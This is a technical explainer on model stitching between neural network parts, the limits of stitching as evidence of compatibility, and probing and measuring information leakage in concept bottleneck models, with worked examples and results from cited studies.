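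## Model stitching: joining parts through a small trained layer

Model stitching is most useful where components exchange hidden activations, because a direct swap can fail there even when neither component is defective. In the earlier pilot study of language models that pass hidden states, accuracy with an unfamiliar sender fell almost to the level with no message. The swap alone couldn't show whether the new message lacked the necessary information or only arranged it differently. A small trained layer between the two parts helps distinguish these cases because it can rearrange what the sender provides but has little ability to perform the sender's task.

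### Two numbers in the wrong order

Suppose an image classifier is split into a first part and a last part. The first part passes on two numbers, the evidence for fur and then the evidence for wheels. The last part outputs "animal" if the first number is larger and "vehicle" otherwise. In this invented example, a photograph of a cat produces (0.9, 0.1) and a photograph of a truck produces (0.2, 0.8), so the classifier gets both right.

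A second classifier, trained from a different random start, measures the same two things but sends the wheel measurement first. Its last part learned to read them in that order, so it is just as accurate. If an engineer connects the second network's first part to the first network's last part, the last part receives the cat as (0.1, 0.9) and answers "vehicle". If every photograph is this clear, accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero.

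A layer that turns (x, y) into (y, x), which is a permutation matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), restores accuracy to 100 percent. No layer could restore accuracy for a third classifier whose first part sends only the sum of the two numbers, because the cat and the truck both give 1.0.

Permutation is the mildest of several differences that a layer might correct. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) ranks them in a hierarchy where each family of maps includes the one before it: permutations, rotations and reflections, invertible linear maps, and affine maps, which also let the layer add a constant to each number. When researchers choose one of these families, they decide which differences between two components to treat as harmless.

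### Definition and procedure

Let a and b be the first and last parts of one trained network, and a′ the first part of another. The stitched network b∘g∘a′ runs a′, passes the result through the stitching layer g, and then runs b. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

P(a′ → b) = min L(b∘g∘a′) − L(b∘a)

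where L is the loss, such as the error rate on test images, and the minimum is over all layers g in the chosen family. If L is the error rate, a penalty of 3 percentage points means that the new first part, with the best layer available, costs three points of accuracy. A penalty of zero or below means that it serves b at least as well as the original did. The penalty has a direction, and a low value for a′ into b doesn't imply a low value for a into b′.

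When the score S is accuracy, the penalty splits the drop in a swap test into two pieces:

S(a, b) − S(a′, b) = [S(a, b) − S(g∘a′, b)] + [S(g∘a′, b) − S(a′, b)]

The first bracket is the stitching penalty, and the second is the amount the layer repairs. In the two-number example, the penalty is zero and the layer repairs all 100 points.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train two networks separately and cut each at a chosen layer.
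2. Freeze the first part of one and the last part of the other, and put a new layer between them.
3. Train only that layer, normally on the original task.
4. Measure the stitched network's error on test data that the layer has not trained on, and subtract the error of the network that supplied the last part.
5. Repeat the test with an untrained first part whose weights are random.

For image networks, the stitching layer is usually a 1×1 convolution. It computes each new channel at a given position as a weighted sum of the old channels at that position, so it can't move information from one part of the image to another. The weights are the same at every position.

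The fifth step checks whether the stitching layer is powerful enough to produce a good result without a trained first part. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained first parts, especially when the cut was deep in the network. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also generally got low accuracy from their random controls, except when the cut was close to the input. A few random layers scramble an image without destroying much of it, and the stitching layer can largely undo the scrambling. A good result is therefore less impressive at an early cut than at a late one.

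### Networks from different seeds and training methods

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Image networks contain millions of redundant weights, and training the same network twice gives different values for them. To find out whether these differences were real or only apparent, Lenc and Vedaldi exchanged parts between networks and checked whether the resulting "Franken-CNNs" performed as well as the originals. *NinaXander* (2026) reports that their pairs included networks trained on photographs of objects and of scenes, and networks of quite different depth.

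Bansal and colleagues used the method more broadly to test how alike good networks are. They describe a "snowflake" extreme, in which every training run produces different internals, and an "Anna Karenina" extreme, named after the novel's opening, in which all successful networks are alike inside. Their results lie close to the second. For six network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they joined pairs with different random starts, testing many depths. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they joined networks that had learned features without labels to a network trained with labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points.

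Replacing the first part of a network trained on 10,000 images with one trained on 25,000 raised the network's accuracy, although the last part stayed frozen. First parts from wider networks, or from later in training, also raised accuracy. Early layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked about as well in the ten-class network as that network's own. Bansal and colleagues see this as a kind of modularity, because better layers can go into an existing network without retraining it from scratch.

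Yosinski and colleagues' experiment on co-adapted layers left open whether upper layers from a separate training run would have worked with the frozen lower ones. Bansal and colleagues' low penalties at middle cuts suggest that they often would, if joined through a suitable stitching layer, though the two studies used different networks. The difficulty in Yosinski's experiment probably came more from relearning the upper layers than from any unique fit between the original layers.

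### Why the layer is small

Bansal and colleagues chose a small layer as a compromise between two other tests. Connecting the parts directly is too strict, since it fails for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Fine-tuning the whole network after the exchange is too lenient, because a random first part can then do as well as a trained one. If the small layer is a 1×1 convolution, researchers can multiply its weights into those of a neighboring layer, so the stitched network has the same design as the originals and no extra capacity.

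A linear layer can still be powerful. One with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,656 adjustable numbers, including the constants. Klabunde and colleagues repeat the objection that invertible linear maps are not all harmless, because such a map can turn almost any set of activations into any other if the layer has more units than the test has examples.

Whether two components can be stitched depends on the family of maps the stitching layer is allowed to use. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reconstructed the activations of one network from those of another with three families of maps. The first allowed only rotations and reflections, the second added uniform scaling, and the third allowed any affine map. The match improved with each larger family for every pair of layers they tested, as their theorem implies. Two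 components can therefore be compatible under affine maps but not under rotations, so a claim that they "can be stitched" should name the family.

### Joining parts without training a layer

*Zero-shot stitching* joins parts without training a layer between them by changing the representation they exchange. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of by the network's activations. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the input's activation vector and the anchor's.

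Suppose the anchors are the cat and the truck from the earlier example, and a new photograph of a dog produces (0.8, 0.2) in the first network. Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the cat and 0.47 with the truck. The second network outputs every pair of numbers in reverse order, which doesn't change the angles, so the similarities are the same. A last part trained on these similarities can take input from either network. The method removes differences of order, rotation and overall scale, but not every linear difference, because many linear maps change angles.

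Relative representations act as a partial interface contract, defined by the anchors. An existing answerer that learned to read one searcher's raw activations would have to be retrained to use them, so they don't test that answerer as it stands. A related method in Moschella (2024), *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, suits frozen parts better because it uses matching examples to estimate a direct translation from one network's activations to the other's. Both methods need some known correspondence between the two sets of data.

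### When distant layers fit

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the low penalties show that corresponding layers do similar work by joining layers that don't correspond. They trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each above 90 percent accuracy, and connected every block of each network to every block of every other. The output of a late layer in one network worked well as input at almost any earlier position in another, so the image could go through much of the same processing twice without harm. The researchers had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbors. Connections from early layers to much later positions worked poorly.

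They offer two explanations. The first is that late layers may keep more detail than researchers had assumed, or that the receiving part may need little detail as long as its input identifies the class. The second is that the stitching layer may send an unnatural pattern that triggers the right answer without resembling the receiver's normal input. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitching layer's output was from the activations the receiver would normally get. It was usually farther away than the output of a layer trained to imitate those activations, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

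Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for unnatural patterns. They compared two ways to fit the layer. *Task loss matching* trains it to make the final answers correct, as in the procedure above. *Direct matching* ignores the answers and makes the layer's output as close as possible to the activations of the original first part:

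min E‖g(a′(x)) − a(x)‖

Here x is an input, and the minimum is again over the allowed layers. For a linear layer this is an ordinary least-squares problem, and Balogh and Jelasity solved it with only 100 images.

They then used each method to pick the best-fitting layer in two cases where the right choice seems obvious. A layer should fit best at its own position within the same network, and at the corresponding position in another network of the same design. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two common designs, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer.

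| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet | Two networks: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |

Random guessing would score 12.5 percent for the ResNet, which has eight positions, and 8.3 percent for the transformer, which has twelve. Task loss matching often failed to pick a layer as its own best match. Direct matching did much better, though between two transformers it was only slightly above chance when judged by accuracy.

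To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to tell its ordinary activations from unusual ones. In most of the task-trained connections, the detector could separate the stitching layer's output from ordinary activations almost perfectly. The receivers were giving correct answers from activations unlike any they had received in training. This happened even for some layers joined to themselves, where the stitching layer initially passed activations through unchanged and training could have left it that way.

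In the two-number classifier, for example, the original first part sends values between 0 and 1, but the last part checks only which number is larger. A stitching layer could send (50, −50) for every animal and still get a perfect score. Those values would violate any sensible contract for the interface, and a last part that also used the size of the numbers might fail on them.

Direct matching penalizes every difference between the activations, even one that the last part ignores. If the original first part also sent the picture's brightness, and the last part never used it, a replacement that didn't send the brightness would match poorly but still work perfectly. Direct matching also requires access to the original first part, which someone who bought only the last part may not have.

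### Colors, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined two networks that had no relevant information in common. They trained one to classify gray handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0 percent accuracy, and the other to classify plain squares in ten colors numbered 0 to 9. They then connected the first part of the color network to the last part of the digit network through a stitching layer, which they trained and tested on the colored squares. The digit network's weights stayed fixed, yet the stitched network classified the colors with 100 percent accuracy at every cut they tried.

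The next experiment had no first part. It used ten random vectors, one per class, with noise added to make thousands of variants of each. These vectors had no relation to any image, yet a stitching layer could connect them to a digit reader with full success. With a network trained on ImageNet, the same method gave 4.8 percent accuracy at the earliest cut, 96.6 percent at the third and 100 percent at all later ones, compared with the network's normal accuracy of 76.1 percent.

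Some linear algebra explains most of this. Suppose the first part sends roughly the same vector m_c for every example of class c, and the last part gives the answer c when it receives a vector t_c. A linear layer with weights G needs to satisfy

G m_c = t_c for every class c

If the ten vectors m_c are linearly independent, some G satisfies all ten equations whatever the targets are. Ten random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost certain to be independent. The layer can work whenever the groups are well separated, regardless of what caused the grouping. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by adding more noise until the groups overlapped, which lowered the accuracy.

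A stitching layer can also be trained on deliberately wrong targets. Smith and colleagues joined a digit reader to itself with a layer trained on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 was labelled 8. The layer learned this shift too, especially at later cuts. A stitching layer can therefore change the meaning of a message as well as its format.

Their birdsong experiment is weaker evidence than its best result suggests. They connected a network trained on photographs to the last part of one trained to recognize ten birds by their songs, and used the combined network to sort ten kinds of photographs. It reached 88.4 percent accuracy, above the birdsong network's normal 78.0 percent, but only when the cut was just before the final layer. It reached 75.6 percent at the cut before that, and much less at earlier ones.

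A cut just before the final layer tests almost nothing about the last part, which is then a single linear layer with weights W. Together, the stitching layer G and the last part compute WG. With ten classes and ten independent rows in W, training can choose G to make WG equal to any matrix with ten rows, which is the same as training a new final layer from scratch. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) shows more generally that when the last part is linear, the best stitched network is no different from a model that reads the new first part with its own linear output. The color experiment is more troubling because stitching succeeded at every cut, including those that left most of the digit reader in place.

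Smith and colleagues also doubt that a failed stitch is strong evidence of incompatibility, since training may have missed a layer that would have worked. Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss matching a fair way to show that two parts are *not* compatible. Their view is reasonable, because a method that succeeds even with noise is unlikely to be too strict. But a single short training run is not enough. A failure is more convincing if it persists after longer training and from several starting points, including the direct-matching solution.

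### Two attempts at a stricter test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to separate networks that rely on different features of the input. The idea is to find out what the new first part ignores, and then check whether the original network ignores it too. The method works as follows:

1. Take a training image x and start a second image x′ from random noise.
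2. Adjust x′ until the new first part gives nearly the same activations for it as for x.
3. Give x′ to the complete original network and record its answer.
4. Train the stitching layer so that the stitched network gives that same answer for x′.
5. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on asphalt, and a new first part measures only the background. It can't distinguish a cat on grass from a plain green square. The original classifier detects fur and wheels, so its output for the green square is undecided. The stitching layer learns to produce that undecided output for green, and the stitched network then fails on ordinary cats. If the first part detected fur instead, an image made to match the cat would need to contain something like fur. The original classifier would classify that image as "animal", and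 the stitching layer would learn something useful.

The main experiment took the last part from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One replacement first part came from a network that had learned to recognize each class by a colored dot the researchers had added to the pictures. This network appeared highly compatible at deep cuts under standard stitching, but its agreement with the original classifier fell to chance under the new method. First parts from another seed or another training method also lost agreement, but less. The new method also reduced a related problem, in which the stitching layer picks up a cue that neither network had used. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the method against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

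Almudévar and Ortega propose a different requirement, that good stitching layers exist in both directions. Under ideal conditions, which include a perfect last part and an unrestricted stitching layer, a′ can replace a without loss exactly when a′ contains all the information about the correct answer that a contains. One successful stitch establishes this in only one direction. For example, an early layer of a network contains all the information in the later layers, which are computed from it, but the later layers have usually discarded some of what the early layer contains. They therefore divide the stitched accuracy by the accuracy of the original network, do the same in the other direction, and keep the lower ratio. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, the two ratios were about equal for many pairs but far apart for a substantial number.

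This requirement works well for Hernandez and colleagues' distant layers, which fit in one direction but not the other. It doesn't distinguish Smith and colleagues' color network from their digit network if color and digit always go together in the test data, because both networks then contain the same information about the correct answer. Smith and colleagues found that each network could replace the other at some cuts when both cues were present. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the two networks are equivalent for that task, and only a different task or different data would separate them.

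Both proposals measure similarity rather than whether one part can replace another. A searcher that matches words and one that matches meanings rely on different features of a question, and either may serve an answerer well. A better searcher should also be compatible in one direction only, since the old one can't provide everything the new answerer needs. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the first parts of wider networks improved narrower networks, but not the reverse. The two-way score would penalize the wider networks for this. An engineer who wants to replace a searcher needs only the stitch from the new searcher to the existing answerer, but should test it on data, such as cats on asphalt, that separates useful cues from accidental ones.

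### A driving system with new perception

Most stitching studies take networks trained independently on one task and cut them wherever the researchers choose. The two halves of each network trained together, so the results are relevant to joint training. But nothing specifies what the first half must pass to the second, and the first half usually receives all the input that determines the answer. In a system of components, the answerer may have its own inputs, and the searcher may depend on an outside source.

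Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, study end-to-end driving systems, a case closer to engineering practice. In these systems, a perception network turns camera images and other sensor data into hidden activations, and a driving policy turns those into actions. Engineers often update perception for new sensors or new data, but changing the policy requires expensive retraining and new safety checks. Li and colleagues froze the old policy and trained a small layer to convert the new perception network's activations into the old format. In the hardest case, a move from real street recordings to a driving simulator, the system kept over 91 percent of its original driving score. Adapting it took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for the alternative.

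Their training method partly answers the objection that a stitching layer can learn the task. They trained the layer so that the old perception system's frozen decoder, when given the layer's output, would reproduce labels for the contents of the scene, and they optionally added direct matching. Driving performance wasn't part of the training, so it served as a separate test. The two perception networks had also trained with the same type of labels, so their activations shared some meaning from the start. Even so, an average score above 91 percent leaves room for serious failures in rare situations.

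### Reading direct and stitched results together

Suppose the developers of the invented search system change its interface so that the searcher sends a vector of activations instead of five passages. The original pair answers 67 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for the answerer alone. The developers test a new searcher both directly and through a stitching layer, then repeat the stitched test with an untrained searcher. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented percentages.

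| Direct exchange | Stitched | Stitched, untrained searcher | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 67 | 61 | The answerer can already read the new searcher's message |
| 61 | 66 | 61 | The information is there in a different arrangement |
| 61 | 62 | 61 | The information is missing, or the layer can't convert it |
| 61 | 66 | 65 | The layer has learned much of the task |

When direct exchange fails but stitching works, as in the second row, the new searcher can do the job with an adapter. This isn't evidence that joint training created conventions that only the original components share, because searchers with different random starts would arrange their activations differently even without joint training. To isolate the effect of joint training, the developers would need to run the same separately trained control as for co-adaptation, using the same kind of stitching layer.

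When both tests fail, the new searcher may be weak, its output may lack something this answerer needs, or the layer may have trained poorly. The developers can start by training a fresh answerer on the new searcher's output. If the fresh answerer does well, the searcher provides useful information, and the problem is in the old answerer or the layer. They can then try direct matching and a somewhat larger layer. If a larger layer works, the information was present in a form that a linear map couldn't convert. If the fresh answerer also does badly, the new searcher is the most likely cause.

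In the fourth row, even an untrained searcher seems to help. It finds nothing, but its activations still contain a scrambled copy of the question, and the layer can learn which answers are common for each kind of question. The new searcher's 66 percent is only one point better than the untrained one's score. Comparing against an untrained searcher won't expose every misleading result. In the color experiment, for example, the first part was a competent network, but for the wrong task. A second control is to train another layer toward deliberately wrong answers, as Smith and colleagues did with shifted labels. If that works equally well, the layer is flexible enough to give the message almost any meaning, and the original success is weak evidence.

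The original pair should also get a trained layer, for the same reason that it should get extra training in a retraining test. Smith and colleagues found that joining a network to itself through such a layer could raise its accuracy, so a new searcher that seems to perform as well as the original may still be worse when both have a trained layer.

As a further safeguard, the developers could withhold part of the problem until the searcher has sent its message. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) used this design with small networks that exchange activations directly. The receiving network had to continue a computation using information that the sender didn't have when it sent its message. In the search system, the developers could give the searcher only the topic, and give the answerer the exact question afterward. Neither the searcher nor the stitching layer could then send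 a finished answer, and the answerer would have to use the message. This wouldn't reveal whether the searcher relies on sound cues, so the developers would still need varied test data.

### A working stitch and the interface contract

Even with these controls, a good stitch is not evidence that the components kept their contract. Bagheri's definitions help show why. For each meaning s, a contract allows a set of valid messages Z_s. The sender conforms if it sends a message in Z_s whenever the meaning is s. The receiver conforms, in the strong sense, if it responds correctly to *every* message in Z_s in every permitted use. A sender and receiver that meet these conditions will work together even if nobody has tested them as a pair.

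A stitching test covers only the messages g(a′(x)) that one layer produces from one sender on the test inputs. Those messages may fall outside Z_s, as in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, and still lead to correct answers. The receiver may also fail on messages inside Z_s that this layer never produces. If the new sender needed the layer, its own messages probably didn't meet the contract, unless the contract doesn't specify how the numbers are arranged.

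A stitching layer can hide a contract violation, such as the private signal in the search system. Suppose one number in the original searcher's vector came to mean "ignore all of this", although the contract defines it as the relevance of the third result. A new searcher follows the contract, and the answerer misinterprets that number. The stitching layer can reconstruct the old signal from the other relevance scores, which are all low when the search has failed, and put it where the answerer expects it. Accuracy returns to 67 percent and the penalty is zero, but the answerer still violates the contract. It will fail with the next searcher that follows the contract until someone trains another layer.

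The number of layers grows with the number of components, since each pair may need its own. Five searchers and four answerers from unrelated sources could need up to 20 layers, and an update to one searcher could require replacing four. Bagheri proposes publishing the meaning of the messages before anyone trains a component, then training each component toward that meaning without access to the others. In small experiments, networks trained separately in this way exchanged activations with considerable success without a layer fitted to the pair. Bagheri doesn't claim that the networks fully conform to the protocol, since the experiments cover only some of the messages and uses that it permits.

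## Interface probing: what the parts actually pass to each other

Swapping and stitching test whether two components work together, but they don't identify which features of the messages between them make this possible. Interface probing examines those messages and changes them piece by piece. It needs only one trained system, not several training runs, and it can identify the learned convention that makes a component hard to replace.

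### Three questions about a message

Researchers need separate tests to determine what information a message contains, which of it the receiver uses, and whether the receiver depends on features outside the interface contract.

To find out what a message contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the message alone. The developers of the invented search system could collect thousands of passage lists, mark the ones for which the encyclopedia had no good passage, and train a probe to predict that mark from the position of the disambiguation page. If the probe beats guessing on new lists, the position carries information about whether the search failed.

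To find out what the receiver uses, testers change the message and watch the result. They can overwrite part of the message with a chosen value, or shuffle whole messages so that the answerer gets the list of passages the searcher made for a different question. If accuracy stays at 67 percent after shuffling, the answerer is getting nothing useful from the passages.

To test whether a component depends on features outside the contract, the developers change only those features and keep the stated meaning. For example, on questions without a good passage, they can move the disambiguation page from third place to fifth, which the contract allows. If accuracy on those questions falls, the answerer depends on the page's position. Mu and colleagues ran this type of test when they reversed the named fields in a web task.

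### Why a probe can't prove use

A probe's accuracy depends only on the message and the property being predicted, not on the receiver. If the developers installed an answerer that ignored the passages and answered from memory, the probe's score would stay the same. Messages also contain a lot of information that no receiver needs. For example, if articles about people tend to be longer than articles about villages, a probe could guess a question's topic from the lengths of the passages, even if the answerer never uses length.

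In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to read visible attributes, such as wing color, from the hidden activations of an ordinary bird classifier. The probes were wrong about 9 percent of the time. They call accurate probing a necessary but not sufficient condition for explaining a model through such attributes. Even if a probe finds a pattern that predicts wing color, nobody knows how to edit the activations to change only the wing color, so it is hard to test whether wing color affects the species the classifier names.

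A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to read. Overwriting the message can also mislead, because the new message may be unlike anything the receiver was given in training, and the receiver may perform badly for that reason alone. If the message contains the same fact twice, overwriting one copy may not change the receiver's output, even though the receiver uses both.

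### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are a good test case because they define what each number passed between their components means, which few jointly trained systems do. One network, the concept predictor, scores named concepts in an image, such as "bone spurs" in a knee x-ray. A second network, the label predictor, receives only those scores and predicts the final label, such as the severity of arthritis. Each score is supposed to represent its named concept and nothing else. A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score, and the label predictor then recomputes the label.

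Write g for the concept predictor, f for the label predictor, x for the image, c for its true concepts and y for its true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair:

- Independent training fits g(x) to c and, separately, f(c) to y. The label predictor learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones in use.
- Sequential training fits g(x) to c, and then fits f(g(x)) to y without changing g. The label predictor can adapt to the concept predictor, but not the reverse.
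- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_c(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_y measures the error in the predicted label, L_c measures the error in each predicted concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. Only joint training lets label errors change the concept scores. If λ is small, joint training favors scores that help the label predictor over scores that match the concepts.

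The bird task has 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The knee task has ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its error is the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted grade and the correct one.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
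| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On birds, joint training removes more than four points of error. Some of this may come from better concept predictions, since 0.3 points on 112 attributes is about a third of an attribute per photograph, and some may come from information that the scores carry beyond the concepts. The table can't separate the two, because a score can fall on the correct side of "yes" or "no" and still carry extra information in its exact value.

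Later papers describe the choice as a trade-off. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the scores closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the label predictor is never trained on noisy predictions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes joint training as giving higher initial accuracy but making corrections less effective.

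### Replacing predictions with true concepts

Overwriting every predicted concept with its true value amounts to a swap test in which the replacement concept predictor meets the contract perfectly. A label predictor that relies only on the contract should do better after this swap, or at least no worse.

On the knee x-rays, most of Koh and colleagues' models passed. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained pair had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any correction. One jointly trained pair failed, with its error rising slightly when true concepts replaced the predicted ones. Koh and colleagues had set λ to 0.01 for this pair, so training put little weight on the concepts. Its label predictor had evidently learned to read the scores in a way that the contract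 doesn't describe.

A weak response to corrections can have other causes. In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the label predictor receives unbounded scores instead of zeros and ones, and these scores have no obvious value for a definite "yes". Koh and colleagues substituted a value near the top or bottom of each score's usual range. Corrections worked better when they trained another joint pair that passed probabilities between 0 and 1, so the format caused part of the original problem. However, the error before correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. On the knee task, even independently trained pairs responded less well when the label predictor was linear, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

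*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes a cleaner test, in which the pair may exchange only one concept. If the label predictor receives only a true yes or no, it can name at most two species, so with 200 equally common species it is right at most 1 percent of the time. This limit does not apply if it receives a score with many decimals. Independently and sequentially trained pairs performed about as well as a label predictor given the true concept, but the jointly trained pair had learned additional information about the label. The paper concludes that in the joint case "there is no concept bottleneck".

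*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applies the same overwriting to teams of agents in a simulated kitchen, testing for leakage by replacing each agent's estimates of the situation with the true values. Agents earned comparable rewards under joint and sequential training, so letting the reward shape the estimates brought little benefit.

### Odd and even digits

The best-known example of leakage appears in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The model predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", but the images contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, so a message that carried only the concepts would never vary, and the label predictor could do no better than chance. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck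 Models*, cite an accuracy of about 69 percent for the original experiment.

The explanation is in the exact values of the scores. A 9 shares some strokes with a 4, so the concept predictor might give it a score of 0.04 for "this is a 4" and give a 0 only 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but if scores near 0.04 belong to odd digits more often than to even ones, a label predictor can learn to use them. More generally, a concept score compresses an image along some direction, and images that differ in other respects often still get different scores.

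Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. A simple classifier reached 67.3 percent accuracy when trained on the scores and 50.5 percent when trained on scores rounded to yes or no. Because they fitted a new classifier in each condition, this probing result shows that the scores contain information about whether a digit is odd or even, but not that any existing label predictor uses it.

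The example doesn't need joint training either. *GlanceNets* (2022) trains the concept predictor only on 4s and 5s, with no odd-or-even task. It then fits a classifier to predict odd or even from the predictor's scores for the other digits, and counts accuracy above 50 percent as leakage. Nothing in the concept predictor's training rewards encoding whether a digit is odd or even. Joint training can add that reward, but leakage can occur without it.

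Rounding stops this leak but also removes legitimate information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one class consists of examples that are truly ambiguous about the concept, so uncertainty is a valid clue to the label. Rounding lowered accuracy on this dataset from 99.7 to 51.9 percent. They recovered most of the loss by making many predictions with randomly chosen units switched off, rounding each one and averaging the results. This method reached 95.2 percent on the ambiguous data but only 50.2 percent on the digits, so it conveyed uncertainty without the leak. Averaging unrounded predictions instead brought the leak back, raising accuracy on the digits to 64.9 percent.

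Lockhart and colleagues believe that rounding prevents leakage completely, but *Promises and Pitfalls* suggests that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. The second view seems right for joint training with many concepts. A message of 112 yes-or-no answers has 2¹¹² possible patterns, and training could produce a few harmless-looking errors that carry a signal.

### Shuffled labels

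An interface that carries only concepts should be useless if the concept labels are nonsense. Park (2026; not the Park behind the earlier search experiments) tests this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by giving each training image the concept labels of another and retraining the whole model. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are unrelated to the images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, should then fall to 1 percent.

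The table compares three models. The first passes on yes-or-no concepts. Park's own model does too, but correcting one concept also updates its estimates of related ones. The third, a "label-free" model, learns 892 continuous scores from a separate program that rates how well images match phrases. The last two columns show results with normal training, before and after Park replaced 50 randomly chosen concepts with their true values.

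| Model | Shuffled labels | Normal labels | Normal labels, 50 concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts | 1.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Park's model | 1.0% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| Label-free | 65.3% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

The label-free model does as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. This resembles the stitching experiments in which layers trained on random vectors succeeded. 892 varied measurements of an image can identify its class even if their names are wrong. A fourth design, which passes on correlated uncertainties about the concepts, leaked much less, reaching 5.0 percent with shuffled labels.

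Shuffling is limited because both components retrain. The result shows what a design lets through when the concepts are worthless, but the same design might use real concepts properly. Overwriting tests the finished model, and here the two tests agree. True concepts help the first two models and hurt the label-free one. On CIFAR-10, the same number of corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7 to 77.8 percent. Format may again explain part of the drop, since a continuous score has no natural value for "yes".

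The label-free model also learns its concept scores before its label predictor, so the largest leak in the table is not evidence that the two components co-adapted.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that predicted concepts give about the label beyond what the true concepts give:

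I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here ĉ stands for the predicted concepts, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the label. In the digit example, the true concepts are always "no" and "no", so they leave 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin flip. If a classifier is right 67.3 percent of the time, at most 0.91 bits of uncertainty remain. The scores therefore leak at least 0.09 bits per image.

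For larger problems, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their average errors, measured as log loss, estimates the leakage. They tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage, most consistently with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Some estimates were negative, though true leakage can't be, so small values from small datasets aren't very reliable. Like other probes, the score can't show whether the model's own label predictor uses the extra information.

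A concept score can leak information about other concepts as well as about the label. For instance, the score for "black wings" might also encode the shape of the beak. If a user then corrects the wing color, the correction may erase information about the beak that the label predictor used.

### The dispute over leakage

Much of the literature treats leakage as a fault to remove. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) change the training objective to penalize information that the concepts carry about the image and reward information they carry about the label. They report less leakage and, often, higher accuracy. For a jointly trained model with continuous scores, one version of the penalty raised accuracy from 70.8 to 72.6 percent on birds and from 79.7 to 86.0 percent on a set of everyday objects. It made almost no difference on a set of animals.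 Removing surplus information doesn't always lower accuracy, at least when the concept list covers most of what the task needs.

Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues that real concept lists rarely include every concept the task needs. If a list for classifying animals omits scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognize reptiles. Some leakage is then necessary for useful accuracy, and the goal should be to control it.

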